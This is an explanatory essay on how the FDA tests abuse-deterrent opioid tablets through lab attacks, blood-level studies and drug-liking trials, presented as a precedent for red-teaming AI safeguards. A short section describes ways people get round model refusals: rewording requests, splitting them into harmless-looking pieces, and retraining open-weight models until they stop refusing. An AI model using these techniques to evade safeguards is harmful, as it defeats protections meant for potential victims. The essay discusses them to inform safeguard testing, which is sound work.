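# Abuse-Deterrent Opioid Testing as a Precedent for Testing AI Safeguards Against Deliberate Misuse

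## Why opioid tablets were redesigned to resist abuse

An abuse-deterrent formulation is a drug product designed to make abuse harder or less rewarding, though not impossible. The main examples are opioid painkillers. Since 2010 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the United States, has judged redesigned opioid tablets by how well they resist deliberate attempts to defeat them. Its evidence comes from laboratory attacks on the tablet, drug levels in the blood, trials in which experienced drug users rate how much they like the effect, and records of abuse once the product is on sale. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models now have a similar testing problem, because some of their users want help with doing harm and will look for ways around any safeguard. Opioid makers faced this problem earlier, and some of their attempts to solve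 it failed badly.

### What an extended-release tablet holds

Opioids are a family of drugs that includes morphine, oxycodone, hydrocodone, fentanyl and heroin. *OxyContin Abuse and Diversion and Efforts to Address the Problem* (2003), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes opioid painkillers as narcotics that relieve pain without making the patient unconscious. People abuse opioids because they also produce euphoria, and an overdose kills by slowing breathing.

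An immediate-release (IR) tablet releases its drug at once, so a patient in constant pain has to take one every four to six hours, day and night. An extended-release (ER) tablet releases the drug slowly. OxyContin, the ER oxycodone tablet that Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996, works for about twelve hours, so a patient takes two a day.

The price of this convenience is the size of the dose inside each tablet. By Purdue's own conversion guide, which the GAO cites, one OxyContin tablet replaced two 5-milligram tablets of Tylox, an IR product, over a twelve-hour stretch, and so held at least twice as much oxycodone as either of them. The stronger versions went much further. OxyContin first came in strengths of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams, and the FDA later approved tablets of 80 and 160 milligrams for patients who were already taking opioids. One 160-milligram tablet held as much oxycodone as 32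 Tylox. (Purdue stopped distributing that strength in April 2001 because of concerns about abuse.)

An extended-release oxycodone tablet releases the drug slowly because of the tablet's structure, not because of the oxycodone itself. Crushing the tablet destroys that structure, so a twelve-hour supply reaches the body in a short time. This can kill someone whose body is not used to opioids. The speed also appeals to people who abuse the drug. *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), the FDA's guidance to drug companies, cites research suggesting that the faster a drug's level in the blood rises, the greater its potential for abuse.

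According to the FDA's timeline of the opioid crisis, the agency expected in 1995 that slow release would discourage abuse because the user would get no immediate rush. It relied on the record of MS Contin, an extended-release morphine tablet used since 1987 without significant reports of abuse. OxyContin's original label repeated this belief. The label also carried a routine instruction not to break, chew or crush the tablets, which the GAO thought may have alerted abusers to a way to misuse the drug.

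The GAO and the FDA give different accounts of what the FDA missed. According to the GAO, the FDA did not recognize that people could dissolve the tablet in water and inject it. The FDA says the 1995 labeling already carried a warning that crushing and injecting the drug could be lethal, but that the agency had no sign that crushing it to swallow or snort would become widespread. On either account, the FDA put too much weight on how the intact tablet behaves.

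By the FDA's figures, the number of people who reported using OxyContin for non-medical purposes rose from about 400,000 in 1999 to 2.8 million in 2003. Overdose deaths involving all prescription opioids rose from 4,000 in 1999 to 16,651 in 2010, according to the FDA's *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products … Were Withdrawn From Sale* (2013), the notice in which the agency ruled out generic copies of the original tablet. The design of one tablet cannot explain all of this harm. Purdue marketed OxyContin heavily to primary care doctors, and sales passed $1 billion a year by 2001. The GAO tried to determine whether abuse was higher in places where the drug was more available, but the data on abuse were too unreliable.

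### Routes of abuse

People abuse opioid tablets by swallowing them whole, chewed or crushed, by snorting or smoking the powder, and by dissolving it and injecting the solution. All of these can lead to addiction or a fatal overdose, but some carry further dangers. Snorting can kill tissue in the nose, palate and throat, according to the FDA. The *Southern African HIV Clinicians Society guidelines for harm reduction* list a fast effect and a risk of airway and lung disease for smoking, and a higher risk of overdose for injection. Injection also spreads HIV and hepatitis B and C through contaminated equipment, and it carries the tablet's inactive ingredients into the bloodstream, where they can damage the lungs and heart valves.

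How common each route is depends heavily on the product. Butler, Black and colleagues (2011), in *Abuse risks and routes of administration of different prescription opioid compounds and formulations*, used intake assessments of 59,792 people who entered substance use treatment at 464 US facilities in 2009, the last full year of the original OxyContin. For each drug, they estimated the share of recent abusers who had taken it by each route. The rows add up to more than 100 percent because many people used several routes.

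| Drug (2009) | Swallowed whole | Snorted | Injected | Chewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocodone (IR) | 89.6% | 17.1% | 1.0% | 16.3% |
| Oxycodone, IR | 82.4% | 26.0% | 5.2% | 17.5% |
| Oxycodone, ER | 62.1% | 44.4% | 22.1% | 16.2% |
| Morphine, ER | 38.9% | 24.2% | 45.1% | 8.9% |
| Oxymorphone, ER | 24.9% | 73.8% | 5.5% | 10.9% |

The two oxycodone rows cover the same molecule, but abusers of the ER version were about four times as likely to inject it as abusers of the IR version. The larger dose in each ER tablet is an obvious explanation, but probably not the only one, because many IR oxycodone products also contain acetaminophen or aspirin, which makes them less appealing to inject. The last row covers the drug in Opana ER, an extended-release tablet from Endo Pharmaceuticals. Before Endo redesigned the tablet, users mostly snorted it and seldom injected it, although the percentages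 are rough because they come from only 149 people, all of them in treatment.

### Abuse, misuse and deterrence

The FDA defines abuse as the intentional, non-therapeutic use of a drug, even once, for a desirable psychological or physiological effect. It defines misuse as intentional use for treatment, but in an inappropriate way. *Regulatory Background and the Evolving Opioid Landscape*, an FDA presentation (McAninch, 2025), gives the wording of current labels, under which misuse also includes treating oneself with a drug prescribed for somebody else. A man who takes his neighbor's oxycodone for a bad back is therefore misusing it, while taking it to get high would be abuse.

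Whether crushing a tablet counts as abuse depends on the purpose, since the physical act may be identical. Some patients crushed the original OxyContin to sprinkle it on food or put it through a feeding tube, and they ran the same risk of a sudden, possibly fatal dose as people who crushed it to get high. A tablet that resists crushing hinders both groups.

Writers on AI use "misuse" to mean deliberate harmful use, such as asking a model for help with a cyberattack, which is much closer to what the FDA calls abuse. The match is loose, because people who abuse opioids mostly endanger themselves, while people who misuse AI models usually intend to harm someone else.

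The term "abuse-deterrent" is contested. The FDA applies it to properties that meaningfully deter abuse even if they do not fully prevent it, and says a company can generally establish them only by comparing its product with another. Butler and colleagues preferred "tamper-resistant" because anyone can still abuse such a tablet by swallowing it. The FDA avoids that term because its rules already use it for packaging.

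### The main designs

The FDA's 2015 guidance groups the designs by how they work. Physical barriers make a tablet hard to crush, cut, grate or chew, while chemical barriers, such as gelling agents, make the opioid hard to dissolve out of the tablet. The reformulated OxyContin has both kinds of barrier. It resists crushing and breaking, and it slowly turns into a thick gel in water.

A second approach adds an antagonist, a drug that blocks the opioid's effect. In some products the antagonist is sealed so that it stays inactive if a patient swallows the product whole but becomes active if someone crushes it. Embeda, which the FDA approved in August 2009, combines morphine with the antagonist naltrexone. Other products contain aversive ingredients that make tampering unpleasant, for instance by irritating the nose of anyone who snorts the powder. Some replace the tablet with a slow-release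 injection or an implant under the skin, which are difficult to manipulate. Another option is a prodrug, a compound that the body's enzymes must convert into the active opioid, so crushing it does not release the opioid. Companies can also combine these methods.

The FDA's web page *Abuse-Deterrent Opioid Analgesics* acknowledges that the technologies on the market do not effectively deter people from simply swallowing the tablets. This difficulty is inherent, because a painkiller has to deliver its opioid to the patient who swallows it and will do the same for anyone else. Nine in ten people who abused hydrocodone swallowed it whole, so for a product like that, even a perfect barrier against snorting would leave most of the abuse unaffected.

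Abuse-deterrent tablets can also cause problems for some patients. People in hospice care, and people who have trouble swallowing, may need a liquid or a tablet they can crush, so the FDA wants opioids without deterrent properties to remain available.

### From OxyContin to Opana ER

The FDA approved OxyContin on December 12, 1995, and the reformulated version on April 5, 2010. On August 10, 2010, Purdue told the agency that it had stopped shipping the original, which the new tablet replaced. The FDA did not approve a label describing the new tablet's abuse-deterrent properties until April 2013.

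Opana ER went through the same kind of change soon after OxyContin. The FDA approved a new formulation in December 2011, and Endo replaced the old tablet in 2012, according to the trade publication Pharmaceutical Processing World. The agency published draft guidance on abuse-deterrent opioids in January 2013 and the final version on April 1, 2015. On June 8, 2017, it asked Endo to take the reformulated Opana ER off the market, after users had shifted from snorting the drug to injecting it. Endo agreed on July 6.

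By then some OxyContin users had moved to heroin. Prescription tablets are no longer at the center of American overdose deaths. Krichbaum, Ahmed and Parker (2026), in *Supporting Patients Prescribed Opioids in the Era of "Fentanyl Free America"*, report that opioid overdose deaths fell by about half between their peak in June 2023 and January 2026. They attribute 85 to 90 percent of opioid deaths to synthetic opioids, mainly illicitly made fentanyl. Redesigning prescription tablets cannot make illicitly made fentanyl harder to abuse.

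### Safeguards, red teaming and an opponent who adapts

In AI, a safeguard is a measure that stops or hinders harmful use of a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type and what the model produces, and suspend accounts. Some also remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. They test safeguards by red teaming, in which people or automated programs try to get harmful help from the model despite the safeguards. The FDA asks for something similar in the laboratory stage of its testing, where a company should keep attacking its tablet until the protection fails.

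People who want to abuse an opioid tablet can adapt when it resists them, a problem most product testing doesn't face. Stomach acid acts on the thousandth tablet much as it did on the first, but a person who fails with one tool can try another tool, another route or another drug, and can tell friends what worked. A good test result therefore covers only the attacks the testers thought of, and it stays useful only until users find a better one. In 2015, the FDA acknowledged part of this problem when it asked companies to consider whether blocking one route might push users toward a riskier one, such as from snorting to injecting.

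People who want harmful help from an AI model have the same freedom. They can reword a request or break it into innocent-looking pieces. If the model still refuses, they can try another, including open-weight models, whose parameters (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, run and alter. Someone with a copy can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and can do so on a private machine, where the developer can't filter requests or suspend accounts.

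## Laboratory attempts to defeat the tablet

The FDA calls laboratory attacks on a tablet Category 1 studies. Chemists break the tablet up, try to extract the opioid, and record how hard that was. Nobody takes the drug in these studies. Categories 2 and 3 are the human trials of drug levels and drug liking, and Category 4 covers abuse after the drug is on the market.

### From simple attacks to sophisticated ones

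In its 2015 guidance, the FDA asks companies to test the product they intend to sell, not an earlier prototype. Xiaoming Xu, a scientist in the agency's laboratories, gave a good reason for this at the FDA's *Pre-Market Evaluation of Abuse-Deterrent Properties of Opioid Drug Products Public Meeting* (2016). Xu's laboratory had made two tablets with very similar ingredients but different manufacturing processes. After the same manipulation, one tablet still resisted extraction and the other released a large amount of drug. The processes had left one tablet more porous than the other. A company that tests a prototype and then changes its manufacturing process could therefore end up selling a tablet that is much less resistant to extraction.

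The chemists also attack a comparison product, often a conventional version of the same opioid. If a similar tablet with an abuse-deterrent label is already on the market, the FDA wants the company to use that tablet instead, which is harder to outperform.

In the mechanical attacks, chemists crush, cut, grate and grind both products with readily available items, and check whether heating or cooling a tablet changes the result. They measure the size of the particles each method produces, because it may affect how fast the opioid comes out.

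Testers then try to extract the opioid chemically from both intact and broken tablets. They begin with common liquids and vary the conditions. If the product contains an antagonist, they also check whether someone could separate it from the opioid. The FDA wants the tests to cover what patients might do to a tablet as well.

The measurements depend on the route of abuse:

- For snorting, chemists measure the range of particle sizes, and the method that makes the finest powder goes forward into later studies.
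- For smoking, they measure how much of the drug turns to vapor before heat breaks it down.
- For injection, they measure how much opioid they can get into a syringe, how thick the liquid is, and whether they can push it out through a needle.

The chemists keep trying until they defeat the tablet's protection. Once a simple method has worked, the FDA sees no need to try more sophisticated ones, or to prolong an attack that has already extracted nearly all the opioid. Stopping there saves a lot of work, since Xu warned that a careless test plan could run to tens of thousands of experiments. It also matches how people behave, because someone who can defeat a tablet easily has no reason to learn a harder method.

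### Effort instead of a pass mark

With enough work, a good chemist can defeat any of these tablets. Rik Lostritto, an FDA official who worked on pharmaceutical quality, accepted this on the second day of the FDA's *Public Meeting on Pre-Market Evaluation of Abuse-Deterrent Properties of Opioid Drug Products* (2016). Every product would fail a test based only on whether anyone could get the opioid out, so the FDA asks companies to report how much effort it takes.

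Lostritto described a tablet's failure point as the point where someone has put in enough energy, knowledge and time to make abuse likely. If it takes a heroic effort to get there, the failure may not matter in practice. Stephen Hoag, a pharmacy professor at the University of Maryland whose research the agency helped to fund, told the FDA meeting that the effort can range from one minute to a PhD thesis. A tablet can be useful if it stops the people at the one-minute end, even though it will not stop the others. (Testers of an AI safeguard could report their results in the same way, for instance as the hours of skilled work an attacker needed.)

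Effort has no natural unit, though, so a method that takes an hour and no skill is not obviously harder or easier than one that takes five minutes and a chemistry degree. The FDA says it can't set a minimum because it expects products to keep improving. It looks at all the evidence together and compares the new tablet with products already on sale.

Comparing a new tablet with an existing one sets a standard only as high as the existing tablet. In laboratory tests, a newer oxycodone tablet did as well as reformulated OxyContin, and sometimes better. For example, it was harder to get into a syringe when chemists followed the typical "recipes" for abusing OxyContin. The National Center for Health Research, which takes no money from drug or device companies, told the FDA in comments on the new tablet that doing as well as an existing deterrent product is not necessarily a high standard. The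 recipes are also a weak point in the tests, because people had worked them out against OxyContin, and a different tablet may have different weaknesses.

The human trials then use the most effective manipulation the chemists find. For each route studied, the FDA wants volunteers to receive the new tablet and the comparator in whatever form releases the most opioid and produces the highest blood levels, because a poorly crushed tablet would make the product look harder to abuse than it is. If neither the laboratory work nor the blood tests show any way to defeat the slow release by mouth or nose, the company may not have to run drug-liking trials for those routes.

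Injection trials depend even more heavily on the laboratory work. Dissolved tablets may not be safe to inject, so researchers give volunteers a specially prepared solution, with an opioid dose based on the laboratory extractions. If the chemists overlooked a better extraction method, the dose will be too small, and nothing in the trial will reveal the mistake.

### Finding out what users would try

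Chemists who have never abused a drug may not guess what an experienced abuser would do. The FDA suggests that it may sometimes be useful to ask people who abuse prescription opioids how they would manipulate a deterrent product, but a company can follow the guidance without doing so.

Hoag's team took a cheaper approach, reading websites and watching YouTube videos where abusers exchanged advice. One familiar method seemed to be losing popularity with the newer tablets, so the team concentrated on a different one. The team used household tools because it assumed most abusers would not order scientific equipment, although Hoag conceded that some might.

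Imitating users closely can make the measurements worse. Household tools wear out, and the result may depend on the technician's hand strength. Hoag's team applied the same manipulations to OxyContin and Opana and got different patterns of particle sizes. The team also broke up everything it tested, whereas one material in Xu's presentation had stayed intact. Hoag wondered whether the equipment explained the difference, but did not know if the two laboratories had tested the same products.

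Standard laboratory equipment can also give misleading results. Xu described a test in which powder from a manipulated tablet floated to the top of the apparatus, turned into a gel and stopped releasing the drug. The measurements alone would have made the tablet look more protective than it was. Xu also warned against copying the very small amounts of liquid that abusers use, because too little liquid can stop the drug from dissolving further. This problem seems difficult to solve, since the test that most closely matches real abuse may also be the least reliable.

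### The equivalence rule for generic tablets

A company that copies a deterrent tablet has a narrower task. The FDA's *General Principles for Evaluating the Abuse Deterrence of Generic Solid Oral Opioid* (2017) recommends that the company show its generic is no less abuse-deterrent than the brand-name product by any potential route of abuse. This applies whenever the brand's label describes deterrent properties, even for only one route.

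The agency worries that people would seek out a generic that was easier to abuse, or would switch to a more dangerous route of abuse if the generic was weaker at deterring it. Simon Budman, an executive at Inflexxion, which tracks prescription drug abuse for drug companies, showed the 2016 meeting an example of the first, an online forum post about oxymorphone. Its writer advised others to get the generic because the brand-name pills had changed and people could no longer crush them.

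Generic drug makers test in tiers. Each tier groups manipulations of similar complexity, difficulty and effort, and each is more demanding than the last. Robert Lionberger, who directed research and standards in the FDA's generic drugs office, told the agency's meeting that a manipulation's tier depends on the time and energy it takes. One consideration is whether a person could find everything needed at home or in a local store, or would need a chemical supplier or industrial equipment.

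Within a tier, the company looks for the most effective attack on each tablet separately, then compares what a similar amount of work gets out of each. The attacks can differ, because the generic may use different materials and have a different weak point. Lostritto likened this to comparing apples and oranges by measuring the sugar in each.

A generic has to match the brand-name tablet only in the tiers of testing that the brand withstands. If the brand resists everything in the first tier but fails in the second, the generic has to match it only in the first, because the brand offers no protection in the second. If the brand withstands the second tier too, the generic has to match it in both. Lionberger considered this an advantage because better brand-name tablets automatically raise the standard for their generics.

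Ten brand-name companies disagreed with the approach. Their spokesman at the meeting, Jeffrey Dayno of Egalet, argued that a fixed series of tiers would miss weaknesses. In the companies' experience, finding a tablet's failure point took repeated rounds of testing, each building on the last. Dayno also showed results for a crush-resistant oxymorphone tablet. A condition that slowed the drug's release in the laboratory made blood levels of the drug peak higher and sooner in healthy volunteers. The brand-name companies concluded that generic makers should have to run all three categories of test before approval.

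They had an obvious commercial interest in making their competitors pay for human trials, but the oxymorphone result still counts against relying on laboratory data alone. Penny Levin of Teva, who spoke for the generic companies, accepted that laboratory tests should be mandatory but wanted human trials only where the science of the particular product required them. Jack Henningfield, a consultant on abuse testing, took a position in between. He said nobody could yet look at a product and predict how a human trial would turn out, but requiring every company to run every test would ignore how important generics are to replacing the older tablets.

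Lionberger answered that the brand-name company had already shown that its design could deter abuse, so a generic maker only had to show that its tablet performed equally well. The FDA kept the tiers in its final guidance. It called for blood-level studies where laboratory methods were unreliable or inadequate, and noted that no reliable laboratory test existed for snorting or swallowing. This outcome was closer to what the generic companies wanted, though the FDA also conceded part of Dayno's point.

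### People who keep trying

The company that makes the tablet also runs the tests, and it benefits if its chemists fail to extract the opioid. The chemists themselves gain nothing from succeeding. Lucinda Buhse, who directed the FDA's testing and research laboratories, told the FDA meeting that companies should look for their products' vulnerabilities as well as their strengths, so that the agency would not have to find the vulnerabilities itself. She added that it often did. Buhse gave no figures, but this is a serious admission about tests that are supposed to find weaknesses. The FDA's laboratories can help by repeating a company's experiments and looking for new lines of attack, but their staff don't want the drug either.

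A test result can go out of date even if nobody invents a new attack. Lostritto acknowledged in 2016 that the agency had no assurance that deterrent properties would last through a tablet's shelf life. They might also change if the manufacturer switched factories, packaging or raw materials. Lostritto wanted companies to find a simple property, perhaps hardness, that they could check routinely as a sign that the protection remained.

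The bigger problem is that users keep experimenting after the chemists have stopped. In 2015 the FDA said it was concerned that abusers may adapt to deterrent technologies over time and find ways to defeat them. The agency may require changes to the label if the technology no longer has a meaningful effect, but by then people are already abusing the product.

Budman called this process "hacking" and reported that, on one forum, discussions of how to abuse a newly launched deterrent product drew 80,000 page views in its first 79 days. Inflexxion had found recipes for defeating nearly every deterrent product. In the two years after Purdue reformulated OxyContin, it found 688 posts about recipes for defeating the new tablet, and 319 of them reported success. These are counts of posts, not of people or separate methods, and as far as Budman's account shows, nobody checked the claims in a laboratory.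 A successful recipe might also take so much time or money that few people would use it.

The forums also show a weakness in measuring the effort needed to defeat a tablet, as laboratory tests do. Discovering a method takes far more work than copying it. One person might spend months finding a method, but once they post the instructions, everyone else needs only the time to follow them. A method at the PhD-thesis end of Hoag's range could therefore move a long way toward the one-minute end without any change in the tablet. Budman wanted the FDA to track every opioid product continuously and reconsider labels every three to five years, which would catch at least some of these changes.

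### Keeping instructions off the label

A Category 1 report contains the best method the company found for defeating its own product. The FDA lets labels describe these studies in general terms to avoid giving readers what it calls a "road map". A label might state that the tablet resists crushing and dissolving with a variety of tools and solvents, without naming any of them. The agency expects much more detail about the human trials, including their main results.

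FDA staff followed the same policy at the public meeting. Xu declined to give details of some methods, and Lostritto told the audience that any vagueness was deliberate. This was a problem for the generic companies, which needed to know how to test their copies. Levin suggested that the agency could brief manufacturers in a closed meeting or through some other private channel.

Secrecy also leaves doctors and outside researchers with only a general statement, from which they cannot tell which attacks a company tried or whether it stopped looking too soon. And it can't prevent abusers from sharing what they have found themselves, as the OxyContin posts show. But a company's chemists have searched systematically, with good equipment and full knowledge of how the tablet works, and publishing their results would spare abusers most of that effort.

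## Human trials of drug levels and drug liking

Chemists can measure how much opioid comes out of a crushed tablet, but not how quickly it reaches the blood or whether people like its effects. Companies have to test these in people, measuring blood levels in Category 2 and liking in Category 3. One study can cover both categories.

### Drug levels in the blood

In a Category 2 study, volunteers take the new tablet and a comparator, both intact and manipulated, and researchers measure the opioid in their blood at set times. Usually the study has a crossover design, in which each volunteer takes every treatment, on different days, so researchers can compare the treatments within the same person. The FDA accepts healthy volunteers if they also take naltrexone, the antagonist in Embeda, to block the opioid's effects. For studies of snorting, it wants only people who have snorted opioids before.

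The main measurements are the peak concentration of the drug in the blood, the time taken to reach it, and early exposure, which is how much drug the blood carries over a short period such as the first half-hour. Two tablets can deliver the same amount of opioid over a day, even if one produces a sharp spike and the other a long, low curve. The FDA looks closely at the early part of the curve because of the suspected link between a fast rise in concentration and abuse.

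*Intranasal Pharmacokinetics of Morphine ARER, a Novel Abuse-Deterrent Formulation* (Webster, Pantaleon and colleagues, 2018) compared MorphaBond ER, an abuse-deterrent extended-release morphine tablet, with MS Contin, the extended-release morphine tablet whose clean record had reassured the FDA about OxyContin in 1995. Recreational opioid users snorted both as powder. Crushing turned MS Contin into something close to an immediate-release drug, with morphine peaking at an average of 49.5 nanograms per milliliter of blood, typically after 1.1 hours. The same dose of crushed MorphaBond peaked at an average of 26.2 nanograms, typically after 1.6 hours, and exposure over the first half-hour was 75 percent lower.

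Researchers sometimes calculate an abuse quotient by dividing the peak drug level by the time taken to reach it. MorphaBond's was 77 percent lower than MS Contin's. Webster and colleagues also found that the quotient tracked drug liking almost perfectly, and they suggested using it as a stand-in for liking. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because they fitted their curves to the average result for each treatment, and only three treatments contained morphine. A smooth curve will pass close to most sets of three steadily rising points. Some of the researchers also worked for Inspirion Delivery Sciences, the company behind MorphaBond.

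Blood levels can't show whether a powder burns the nose or whether participants enjoyed the drug, so researchers have to ask them.

### How a drug-liking trial works

For Category 3, the FDA prefers a randomized, double-blind crossover trial. Each volunteer takes the manipulated deterrent tablet, a placebo and a positive control in random order. The positive control is an opioid that people reliably like, usually a conventional version of the same drug. Neither the volunteers nor the staff know which treatment is which.

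The volunteers are recreational opioid users who have experience with the route of administration under study. They are generally not physically dependent on opioids. The FDA doesn't want trials to include people who are in or seeking treatment for drug abuse, because taking part could lead them to relapse.

The FDA (2018) described one such trial in a briefing for its outside advisers. The trial tested MNK-812, an immediate-release oxycodone tablet that the drug company SpecGx designed to resist crushing, to form a gel, and to fizz irritatingly on contact with moisture. Volunteers had to have used opioids recreationally at least five times in the past year and to have snorted drugs at least three times. They first took naloxone, an opioid antagonist that brings on withdrawal in people who are dependent, so that the researchers could exclude those people.

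In the qualifying phase, volunteers then tried the opioid and a placebo without knowing which was which. To continue, they had to rate their liking of the opioid at 65 or more and at least 15 points above the placebo, and rate the placebo between 40 and 60. Many people fail this kind of test. In the morphine trial, 48 people passed the naloxone test but only 27 qualified, although some of the others may have failed because they couldn't snort the full amount of powder. Someone who can't tell an opioid from a placebo is unlikely to notice a difference between two opioid tablets, so the qualifying phase makes the trial more sensitive. It also means the scores come from people who respond clearly to the drug and may not be typical of everyone who tries it.

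The central question in the MNK-812 trial was "Do you like the drug effect you are feeling now?" Volunteers answered it ten times over 12 hours, each time marking a line from 0 (strong disliking) through 50 (neither liking nor disliking) to 100 (strong liking). Each person's highest mark is the drug liking Emax, the main result of the trial. After 12 and 24 hours, volunteers also rated whether they would want to take the drug again.

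It is difficult to hide from volunteers what they are snorting. In the MNK-812 trial, volunteers swallowed a tablet and snorted a powder at every session, and at most one of the two contained oxycodone. The FDA suggests putting the powder in an opaque container with a narrow neck and a straw already inside. Even so, an experienced user may recognize a coarse or irritating powder. The precautions can also interfere with the measurements. Webster and colleagues added filler to the MS Contin powder to match the volume of the other treatments, and they thought this was why its time to peak varied so widely between people.

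### The test a tablet has to pass

A trial first has to show that it can detect liking at all. For this, the control's average Emax must beat the placebo's by a margin of at least 15 points. The main test then compares the control with the deterrent tablet. If C is the average Emax for the control and T is the average for the manipulated deterrent tablet, the company has to show that

C − T > d × (C − 50)

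where d is a number between 0 and 1 that the company fixes before the trial. Since 50 is neutral, C − 50 is how much people liked the control, and d is the share of that liking the new tablet has to remove. The result must be statistically significant at the 2.5 percent level, so a tablet that only just matched the margin would pass by luck about once in 40 trials.

Suppose the control averages 90, the deterrent tablet averages 70, and d is 0.1. People liked the control by 40 points, so the margin is 4. The actual difference is 20 points, which is half of 40, so the tablet has reduced liking by 50 percent and passes easily. But a tablet that averaged 85 could pass too, if the trial was large enough, although it would have removed only an eighth of the liking. The choice of d matters a lot, as the same invented control shows:

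| Value of d | Margin when C is 90 | The deterrent tablet must average below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 points | 86 |
| 0.3 | 12 points | 78 |
| 0.5 | 20 points | 70 |

At 0.5, the tablet that averaged 70 would fail, because the difference has to be larger than the margin. The FDA's guidance doesn't recommend a value. It says that more research is needed on what counts as a clinically significant difference in liking, and that the agency will decide case by case.

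Averages can also mislead. A tablet that averages 70 might have lowered everyone's score from 90 to 70, or it might have lowered half the scores to 50 and left the other half at 90. The FDA therefore asks for a second analysis based on each person's own percent reduction:

(c − t) ÷ (c − 50) × 100

Here c and t are one person's Emax scores for the control and the deterrent tablet. Anyone who scored the control at 50 or lower counts as having no reduction.

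An alternative is to measure liking from each person's placebo score instead of from 50, but the FDA found that this inflates the percentage reduction for people who score the placebo high. For example, two people might both score the control at 90 and the deterrent tablet at 70. If one scores the placebo at 50, the reduction is 20 points out of 40, or 50 percent. If the other scores it at 65, the reduction is 20 out of 25, or 80 percent, even though the tablet lowered both scores by the same amount. This matters in practice because about a tenth of subjects score the placebo above 65, even in trials with a qualifying phase.

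In the responder analysis, a responder is anyone whose reduction is at least d. The company can test either whether more than half the subjects are responders or whether the median reduction is greater than d. This would catch the tablet that worked for only half the volunteers. A small d is still a problem, though. If d is 0.1, a person whose score falls from 90 to 86 counts as a responder.

### The RoxyBond trial

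Inspirion's RoxyBond was the first immediate-release opioid whose label described abuse-deterrent properties. Its snorting trial combined Category 2 and Category 3 testing. According to Inspirion's *RoxyBond Briefing Document* (2017), 31 recreational opioid users entered the treatment phase and 29 completed it. In each session, participants took 30 milligrams of oxycodone or a placebo. The figures below come from the tablet's FDA label and are averages, except for the times to peak, which are medians.

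| Treatment | Drug liking Emax | Would take again | Peak in blood (ng/mL) | Time to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional tablet, crushed and snorted | 82.9 | 82.1 | 55.6 | 1.7 hours |
| RoxyBond, crushed and snorted | 71.1 | 62.2 | 40.0 | 2.3 hours |
| RoxyBond, swallowed whole | 81.5 | 77.3 | 57.0 | 1.3 hours |
| Placebo | 53.4 | 41.9 | – | – |

RoxyBond lowered the average liking score for snorting by 11.8 points. The conventional tablet scored 32.9 points above neutral, so the reduction in the averages is about 36 percent. The margin would be 3.3 points with d at 0.1 and 13.2 points with d at 0.4, and RoxyBond would fail at the higher value.

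Of the 29 people, 25 liked the snorted RoxyBond less than the conventional tablet, and the other 4 showed no reduction in liking. The reduction was at least 30 percent for 17 people and at least 50 percent for 6 of them.

Total oxycodone exposure from the snorted powder was only about 7 percent lower than with the conventional tablet, so RoxyBond mainly slowed the drug down, as one would expect from a design that works by delay. This fits the idea that speed matters to people who snort.

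The third row of the table shows that people who swallowed RoxyBond whole liked it about as much as they liked snorting the conventional tablet, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. They had little reason to snort RoxyBond, since swallowing it was easier and felt better. Discouraging snorting may be worthwhile, but RoxyBond did nothing to make swallowing less enjoyable, and swallowing was the most common way to abuse immediate-release oxycodone.

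OxyContin's snorting trial had a weaker result. Thirty users entered it and 27 finished. The label text that the FDA reproduced in its 2018 briefing gives an average liking score of 80.4 for finely crushed reformulated OxyContin and 94.0 for the original tablet. That is a reduction of 31 percent in the averages, not far from RoxyBond's. Yet 12 of the 28 people in this comparison had no reduction at all, and only 10 had a reduction of 30 percent or more. The label described the new tablet's scores as "numerically lower", without claiming that the difference was statistically significant. Part of the effect may also have come from spillage, since granules of the new tablet fell out of the nostrils of ten volunteers. (Knoa Pharma's *OXYCONTIN (oxycodone hydrochloride) extended-release tablets* (2026), the current label, still has a section on abuse-deterrence studies.)

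### When people like a drug but don't want it again

In the MNK-812 trial, 38 people completed all the treatments. The crushed and snorted tablet had an average liking score of 77.4, compared with 82.7 for conventional oxycodone. The 5.3-point difference was statistically significant when the FDA set d at 0, which requires only that the new tablet score lower. It was not significant with d at 0.1, which sets a margin of about 3.3 points. The average difference exceeded that margin, but with only 38 people the researchers couldn't rule out a true difference below it, so even a low margin can stop a weak product if the trial is small.

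However, the volunteers were less willing to take snorted MNK-812 again than conventional oxycodone, with average scores of 46.4 and 77.0. The placebo scored 50.1, so they were no more willing to repeat MNK-812 than to snort a powder with no drug in it. The two tablets produced almost identical peak levels of oxycodone in the blood, but people found MNK-812 very difficult to snort, and about a quarter of them coughed or had discomfort in the nose. It seems that they liked the drug nearly as much once it took effect, but didn't want to snort MNK-812 again to get that effect.

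In the drug-liking trial of Arymo ER, an extended-release morphine tablet, liking fell when volunteers took it by mouth, but there was no statistically significant fall in their willingness to take it again. The FDA decided it couldn't conclude that the tablet would deter abuse by mouth.

The FDA treats liking in the moment as the main measure because it appears to correlate most directly with abuse potential, but it also wants to see the pattern across all the measures. There is a good case for giving the other question more weight, because someone deciding whether to buy a tablet a second time remembers the whole experience, including the burning nose. But a person in a clinic who has just had an unpleasant hour may underestimate how much they would tolerate later, especially if they became dependent.

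A single highest score also does not show how long the pleasure lasted. The FDA acknowledges that results may be difficult to interpret when people like a product less than the control but for longer.

### What volunteers can't do in a trial

Because most volunteers are not dependent, the trials leave out many of the people who are most at risk. A dependent user may take an opioid to avoid withdrawal and care much less about how pleasant it is. Trials in dependent people are possible, and the FDA's 2018 briefing includes one of Targiniq ER, which combines oxycodone with the antagonist naloxone, in 29 people who were taking methadone for opioid dependence. They gave the chewed tablets an average liking score of 54.6, against 77.9 for an oxycodone solution and 54.4 for placebo. The result is strong, but it is little evidence of how well tablets would do if they relied on hardness or gel and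 contained no antagonist.

The volunteers also can't choose how they take the drug. Staff prepare the powder by the method the company's chemists chose in the laboratory, and everyone gets the same dose. In the MNK-812 trial, volunteers had ten minutes to snort it and couldn't blow their noses for two hours. Nobody could add a second tablet or rinse out the irritant. These restrictions probably make a tablet seem more effective at deterring abuse than it would be with a determined user.

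The trials may understate how well RoxyBond deters snorting, because the volunteers received both powders ready to snort. Of the household tools Inspirion tried on RoxyBond, only an electric one produced a fine, even powder, while a mechanical tool crushed the conventional tablet in seconds. The volunteers' scores don't reflect this difference in effort, which might have put some real users off.

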